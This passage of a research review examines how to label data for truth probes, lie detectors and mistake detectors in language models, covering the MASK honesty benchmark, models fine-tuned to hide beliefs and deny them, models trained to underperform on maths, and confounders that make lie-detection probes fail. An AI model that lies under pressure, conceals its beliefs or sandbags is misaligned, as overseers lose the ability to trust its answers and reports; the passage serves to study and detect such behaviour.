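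The misplaced threshold is a bigger problem for a knowledge filter than the information missing from the output. A filter that required Qwen3-0.6B's answers to be correct would keep all 600 valid conclusions and none of the invalid ones, so the remaining data could not be used to train a two-class probe. Subtracting the median margin, so that half the answers become "yes", also gave an accuracy of 81%. This requires knowing that half the statements are true, but not which ones. Estimating the bias from inputs with no content, as Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, gave only 56%.

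A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the order of the answers, and therefore K, unchanged. Villuri and colleagues' finding that almost everything reaches the output of an 8-billion-parameter model also may not carry over to recall. Their model only had to reason from premises supplied in the prompt, whereas Gekhman and colleagues tested facts that the model had to recall.

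Better prompting could still narrow the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their P(True) prompt asked the model to answer "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect and included no worked examples, while the probe trained on 2,000 questions. Villuri and colleagues found that asking for arbitrary letters could badly distort a model's scores. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards. P(True) was the best external score in *Inside-Out*, so it can't have failed this badly there, but answers in words might have worked better.

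Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to recall apparently hidden knowledge, but only in the right context. In their tests, letting a model reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that it had encoded but could not recall directly. A filter that allows reasoning would therefore keep many facts that a filter requiring direct answers would reject. But the model may work out an answer that it never stored, and a probe reading the bare statement may find no trace of that answer.

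### Comparing probes with stronger baselines

Studies of hidden knowledge often have the model write an answer, then train a probe to predict whether that answer is correct. The text of the answer may predict this as well as the activations do. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves and built a baseline from ten features of the text's length, format and completeness. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to detect from such features.

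They first labelled the answers automatically by checking for expected keywords. On new kinds of problem, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. They then had two strong language models judge whether each conclusion was correct, and the share marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5% under the strict standard. With these labels, the text features had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the probe 0.818.

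The keyword labels created a false signal because they depended partly on the wording and length of the answer. A probe that detected those properties could predict the labels without detecting correctness, and it would still predict them on new problems labelled the same way. Successful transfer therefore doesn't rule out this error. Knowledge filters that grade open-ended answers by matching text carry the same risk.

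Truth probes trained on statements written by researchers avoid some of these problems, because the model's writing style can't reveal the label. But the wording of the statement can still contain clues to it. In the yes/no version of the logic task, a probe had an AUC of 0.817 even when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so it could often predict the label from the conclusion alone.

A weak measure of the model's output can also make knowledge look hidden. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds a direction from fifty questions. For each question, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong answers from the activation of the correct one, then it averages these differences across the questions. On a new multiple-choice question, the method picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along that direction.

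They report that, across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction beat the models' output by up to 32 percentage points on two sets of knowledge questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. The output score was the log probability of each answer's text given the question. This can be a poor measure of what a model knows, because unusual phrasing makes a correct answer improbable.

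The large gains therefore don't show that the knowledge was missing from the models' output. A stricter test would compare the direction with a prompt that lists every answer as a lettered option. The two methods would use different information, because the direction scores each answer separately while the prompt shows the model all of them at once. But anyone can write such a prompt, so knowledge should count as hidden only if the prompt fails to elicit it.

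The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions about misconceptions. This might mean that models repeat misconceptions that their activations represent as false. It might also mean that fifty examples are enough to learn the style of the dataset's true answers.

If the first explanation is right, filtering could make a probe less accurate on misconceptions. The TruthfulQA direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions for ordinary knowledge questions in two of the smaller models, and a direction fitted to science questions didn't transfer to TruthfulQA, so a probe trained only on facts such as capital cities could fail on misconceptions. However, a filter would keep the misconceptions that the model rejects, and a researcher could make sure that the training set included plenty of them.

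Some errors may leave no useful trace in the activations. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors that draw on associations the model has learned about the subject from errors that don't. Activations for the first kind largely overlapped with those for correct answers, so standard detectors failed on them. Activations for the second kind formed separate clusters, and these errors were easy to detect. Filtering out a fact that produces the first kind of error probably loses little, because a probe could learn little from the activations.

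### Facts that people cannot label

Training with world labels excludes every fact that people can't check, whether or not a filter first compares the model's answers with those labels. The only way to use a supervised probe on such facts is to train it on easier ones and hope that it transfers.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), using models they had trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, making 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For addition, the error was to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

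They called the easiest quarter of each dataset "easy" and the hardest quarter "hard". For addition, difficulty depended on the size of the smaller number, and for questions about cities it depended on population. They trained probes on Alice's easy examples, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. The probes therefore had to generalize to harder questions and false answers at the same time.

Training on Alice's examples leaves open what the probe will learn, because the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same. Known facts create the same ambiguity. On Bob's examples the two differ, so the test shows which one the probe follows. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as

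recovered share = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method, a logistic regression that used activations for both possible answers, had an AUC of 0.79 and recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the test involved false answers but no increase in difficulty.

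Probes trained where the model's answers are true can therefore still track the truth where its answers are false, even on harder questions. Probes on middle layers usually matched the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over chance, on data like its training data, is at least 95% of the best layer's. This rule doesn't require labels for the hard questions.

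The evidence is weaker for factual recall. Logistic regression on the final token recovered 90% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 43% on science questions. On state and provincial capitals and on book authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the recovered share to mean much. Several of the clearest successes were on arithmetic, sentiment and whether one sentence implies another.

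The knowledge in these models was also hidden only in some contexts. A filter that used prompts with Alice's name would keep most of the facts that the model got wrong when the prompt named Bob. The study therefore supports filtering under neutral conditions and then using the probe where the model may answer falsely. It doesn't test facts like those in *Inside-Out*, which the model failed to produce in a thousand attempts.

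Mallen and colleagues could calculate the ceiling because people could label all of the hard questions. The ceiling shows how well a probe can do when it trains with correct labels, so it helps to explain a low score. Without those labels, a researcher who sees uncertain scores on hard questions can't tell whether the probe has failed to transfer or the model doesn't know the answers.

Later tests of transfer from easy to hard data were less encouraging. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, which a current model almost certainly knows, and tested it alongside other methods on harder tasks. In one, Llama 3.1 8B had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them,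 chosen at random. In another, Llama 3.1 70B judged a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions. A good method would give confident scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the opinions, which have no settled answer.

All existing methods did significantly worse on datasets with these difficulties than on ordinary ones, and none was reliable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* likewise found that probes trained on simple facts transferred well to similar facts but poorly to harder factual tasks. Bao and colleagues may therefore have succeeded with exam questions because each question, once paired with an answer, resembles a simple statement.

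Training on harder examples might help, but the evidence from training whole models is mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one group of studies in which training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data, and another in which hard data gave better results. It criticises earlier work for dividing data into just "easy" and "hard", and instead estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models. A researcher could grade truth probe data the same way, train on known facts at one level of difficulty, and measure accuracy at each higher level where labels exist. This would show how quickly accuracy falls as difficulty rises, before the probe is used on facts that nobody can check.

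## Which labels suit lie detection, and which suit catching mistakes?

A lie detector needs labels based on what the model believes, and a mistake detector needs labels based on the facts. The two also need different statements, because a model can't lie about something it has no view on, but many of its mistakes come from facts it doesn't know.

### Honest mistakes and lies

Suppose the model in the running example answers a true/false question about each of the 1,000 statements, and pressure makes it contradict its own view 10% of the time. It guesses on the 150 unknown statements.

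| The model's view | What it answers | Number | Is it a lie? | Is it false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its view | 720 | No | No |
| Correct | The opposite | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong | Its view | 45 | No | Yes |
| Wrong | The opposite | 5 | Yes | No |
| None | A lucky guess | 75 | No | No |
| None | A wrong guess | 75 | No | Yes |

The model gives 200 false answers, but only 80 of them are lies. If a researcher labelled every false answer as a lie, 60% of the "lies" in the training data would be honest mistakes. That share would be 20% if the model contradicted its view half of the time, and 94% if it did so only 1% of the time. World labels therefore work worst for models that rarely lie.

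A detector trained on these labels could do fairly well by recognising unfamiliar subjects, but it would then flag an honest but ignorant model as lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say they would not expect a detector to catch a model that gives a wrong answer about an event after its training data ends. They recommend looking only for cases where the model believes one thing and says the opposite.

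### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

The MASK benchmark applies this distinction by comparing two sets of answers. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some other goal. Separate, neutral questions establish what the model believes. The benchmark's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *MASK*, describes the procedure for these questions:

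1. Ask the model directly about the claim three times. If the answers vary, the model has no belief.
2. If they agree, ask two related questions. If those answers fit the first three, the model has a belief. Otherwise it has none.
3. Use another language model to extract the claim from the answer given under pressure, and compare it with the belief.

Whether the model lied doesn't depend on the answer key, so MASK can include examples where the model's belief is wrong. Tyagi and Heimersheim drop these examples.

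Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A test that used accuracy to measure honesty would have ranked the larger models as more honest, even though they tended to lie more. In early 2025, ten leading models lied on between 27% and 63% of the examples. The best models on the current leaderboard lie on about 4%.

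MASK's honesty score is the share of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs raise the score. Together these make up about 25–35% of results. In the running example, the model has a belief about 850 of the 1,000 statements and lies about 85 of them, which gives a score of 91.5%. If it had a belief about only 500 and lied at the same rate, it would score 95%. Dividing the number of lies by the number of statements the model has a belief about gives 10% in both cases, so this is the fairer way to compare models that differ in knowledge.

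Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the final results matched MASK's automatic ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive answers.

### When a prompt changes what the model believes

MASK assumes that a model still believes under pressure what it says under neutral questioning. Smith and colleagues doubt that this always holds. In one experiment, they used a system prompt to tell Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. If the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim was honest, even though it contradicted what Gemini says elsewhere.

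Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, which counts against the explanation that Gemini was merely following instructions.

Models may also treat MASK's prompts as fiction. In one prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent whose facility has had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, but surrounded the reply with descriptions of its own posture and voice, as in a novel. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model writing this way intends to deceive anyone. The prompt comes from a group of examples that supply the relevant facts themselves. These examples make up 27% of MASK's private test set, and MASK includes no belief questions for them.

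The reply to the President is a lie if lying means contradicting what the speaker believes, but perhaps not if it also requires an intention to mislead. GPT-4o's later admissions don't show whether it had that intention, since an actor would also admit that their lines were false. A dataset should therefore state which definition its labels follow.

Researchers can ask a model what it believes in a separate conversation, but they then have to assume that its beliefs are the same in both. Asking in the same conversation avoids that assumption, but a model that is keeping up a lie may lie again.

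### Lie detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on both prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, they collected about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that had passed their neutral-prompt filter, using 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying. Across 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

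The filter removes honest mistakes from the test, so a falsehood detector and a lie detector would score almost the same. Cooney and colleagues also accept that some role-playing prompts may change the model's belief. They see the dataset mainly as a way to compare detectors.

Fine-tuning a model to lie could produce more realistic tests, but only if the model still holds the belief it contradicts. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to hide. In three families, the developers had checked only that the model showed the intended behaviour. In another, a model trained to treat its user as female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time on new tasks.

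Asking such models about themselves may not help, because many are based on Llama 3.3 70B. Even without the extra training, about 18–20% of its answers falsely reported hidden traits, compared with 0–2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing about a hidden belief, then deny it in their answer. One model's hidden belief is that its user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked about the user's gender, it answers that it has no information. Researchers can't label this denial using facts about the world, because it is a lie whether or not the user is female.

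They discarded answers when the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, and tested whether some of the beliefs affected how the models handled new tasks. Among models with a belief about the user's gender, those built on the older base model acted on it in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one in 78%. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

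The table compares median results for three detectors on prompted lies and on these models. The first was trained on facts placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second reads the activation at the model's answer to a question about whether it lied. The third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
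|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the threshold. The two probes have the same AUC on trained lies, so they rank answers about equally well, but the instruction probe's threshold leaves its accuracy close to chance. Cooney and colleagues set all the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

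To find out whether training caused the failures, they also prompted an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning probably explains its drop in accuracy. The other two detectors were near chance even here, which suggests they never worked on this kind of lie. Knowledge filters were not enough to prevent these failures, since Cooney and colleagues had trained both the "Did you lie?" probe and the unrelated-questions detector on questions the model could answer correctly.

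A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to confirm the beliefs, so the test favoured this detector. They describe this as a form of circularity, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself lie detection. Any test with verified lies can include only lies that some method can already detect, and the lies that matter most may be harder to detect.

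The circularity matters less if the aim is only to help auditors find bad behaviour. Cooney and colleagues suggest that labels based on what the model does may be enough for this purpose, even if the detector responds to something that merely accompanies lying. They think current detectors are far from being able to support strong claims about a model's beliefs.

### Confounders that a knowledge filter leaves in

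*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* defines a model's beliefs by the answers it gives as its default assistant persona, which avoids the question of what it believes while playing a role. The researchers sampled five answers to each question under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and kept only the questions the model answered consistently and correctly. Any answer that contradicts the default belief counts as a lie, even if it fits the character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a false answer can mislead a user whatever the model's internal reason for giving it.

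The researchers wrote prompts for 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of *Star Trek*'s Federation. Three models each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, giving 8,916 answers. They then tested eight types of probe from earlier work in two ways. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the other, both answers followed the character's prompt, so only the answers differed.

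Many of the probes did much worse when the prompt was the same. To investigate, the researchers built three further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the conversation reward false answers, so the model becomes more likely to give one.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree.
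- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B on three of the five tests. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Each answer's own prompt | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
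|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts stated in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Filtering for knowledge can't remove these confounders, and it may strengthen one of them, likelihood. The filter keeps questions that the model ordinarily answers correctly, and for those the correct answer is usually also the more likely one. It discards questions for which a wrong answer was more likely, which are the ones that would help a probe distinguish truth from likelihood.

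The new probe was trained on simple facts in three formats: affirmative statements, negated statements and yes/no questions with a misleading instruction. For example, the model is told always to answer "No", then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible answers, with "Yes" labelled as honest. The correct answer breaks the instruction and is improbable, so the probe can't rely on compliance or likelihood. The labels are ordinary world labels, on facts that a 70-billion-parameter model very probably knows. The improvement came mainly from presenting those facts in more varied situations.

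Its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that confounder. The results with characters are better evidence, but other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Because the dataset contains only questions the models answered correctly as assistants, it can't show whether any of these probes would mistake an honest error for a lie.

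In a post on its Alignment Science blog, the AI company Anthropic suggests that earlier detectors may also have failed because researchers trained them on lies the model had not produced itself. This may explain some of the failures, but the new probe worked well on the models' own answers after training only on text that the researchers had supplied.

### Why a mistake detector needs facts the model doesn't know

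Now suppose the model faces no pressure and answers the same 1,000 questions as well as it can. It gives 125 wrong answers, 50 from contrary beliefs and 75 from bad guesses. A filter that keeps only correctly answered questions would remove all 125, so the detector would have no mistakes to learn from. Removing only the unknown statements would still discard the 75 bad guesses, which are 60% of the mistakes.

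In practice the share may be higher, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B in the TriviaQA experiments by Simhi and colleagues.

Familiarity can mislead a truth probe or a lie detector, but it is useful for catching mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 questions are open-ended and the model guesses right on 10% of the 150 it can't answer. It then makes 185 mistakes, 135 of them on unfamiliar facts. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar question would catch 73% of the mistakes, and 90% of its warnings would be correct. It would miss all 50 contrary beliefs, so the detector should learn more than familiarity.

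For catching mistakes, the labels need to come from the world, because labels based on the model's beliefs would mark its false beliefs as correct and teach the detector to approve them. The answers should come from the model, because it may never make the errors that a researcher would invent. This fits the earlier finding that detectors trained on a model's own errors did better than those trained on generic errors.

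### Labels that hide the style of the answer

A probe trained on the model's own answers may learn to detect their length or style instead of their correctness, as the logic experiments by Villuri and colleagues suggested. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and having the probe predict whether the added word is right.

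| Model's answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | Agrees |
| Correct | "False" | Disagrees |
| Wrong | "True" | Disagrees |
| Wrong | "False" | Agrees |

Suppose there are equal numbers of short and long answers, and 70% of the short ones are right while 70% of the long ones are wrong. With ordinary labels, a probe that measured only length would be 70% accurate. With these four classes, half of the short answers and half of the long ones have the label "agrees", so a probe that measured only length or only the added word would be 50% accurate.

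A probe could still exploit answer length by combining it with the word that follows the answer. If it predicted "agrees" for short answers followed by "True" and long answers followed by "False", it would be right 70% of the time. A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way, but a neural network can, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may do something similar.

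They sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA training questions from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and marked each answer by comparing its text with a reference answer. They kept questions whether or not the model knew the answer. They then tested the probes on new TriviaQA questions and, without further training, on questions from HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The table gives AUCs.

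| Model | Test questions | Network, ordinary labels | Network, four classes | Linear probe, four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | HaluEval | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| | PopQA | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| | HaluEval | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| | PopQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
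| | HaluEval | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| | PopQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

On the two unfamiliar datasets, the network trained with four classes beat the one trained with ordinary labels in five of six comparisons. For Gemma and Llama, ordinary labels did better on TriviaQA itself, which would make sense if those labels let the probe learn shortcuts specific to that dataset. Qwen doesn't fit this pattern, because its ordinary-label probe was much worse even on TriviaQA.

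The linear four-class probe also beat the ordinary-label network in five of the six transfer tests. A linear probe is less able to combine length with the added word, so this is some evidence that the four-class probes detect more than shortcuts. But the four-class probes read the activation at the added word, while the ordinary-label probes read it at the end of the answer. The word "True" or "False" may prompt the model to assess the answer, which could help a probe regardless of which labels it was trained on. Bhandari and colleagues say that training ordinary-label probes at the added word would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of where the probe reads.

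The world labels were also flawed because the text comparison marked a response as wrong when the model asked which of several people a question meant. These clarifying questions made up 22% of Llama's PopQA answers and 16% of Qwen's, compared with about 1% on TriviaQA. They make no factual claim, so they belong in a separate category. Even with better labels, AUCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on new datasets are too low to rely on for individual answers, although larger models may give clearer signals.

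### Training and test data for each use

A test set limited to statements the model knows about can make a detector of false answers look like a lie detector. A detector that flagged every false answer in the first table of this section, and no true ones, would score perfectly as a lie detector on the 800 known statements. On all 1,000, it would catch 80 of the 85 lies but also flag 120 honest mistakes, so only 40% of the answers it flagged would be lies. Tests of lie detectors should therefore include honest mistakes, even when the training data do not.

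The table below applies this to the running example, using answers given under pressure for lies and ordinary answers for mistakes.

| Use | Statements to keep for training | Label | Test set to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies | The 850 on which the model has a settled view | "Lie" if the answer contradicts the model's view in that situation (85 lies, 765 honest answers) | New lies and honest answers under the same prompts, with a separate false-alarm rate for honest mistakes (here, 45 from contrary beliefs and 75 from wrong guesses) |
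| Catching mistakes | All 1,000, using the model's own answers | "Wrong" if the answer conflicts with the reference source (125 wrong, 875 right) | All new answers at their natural error rate, on familiar and new topics, with separate results for contrary beliefs and wrong guesses |
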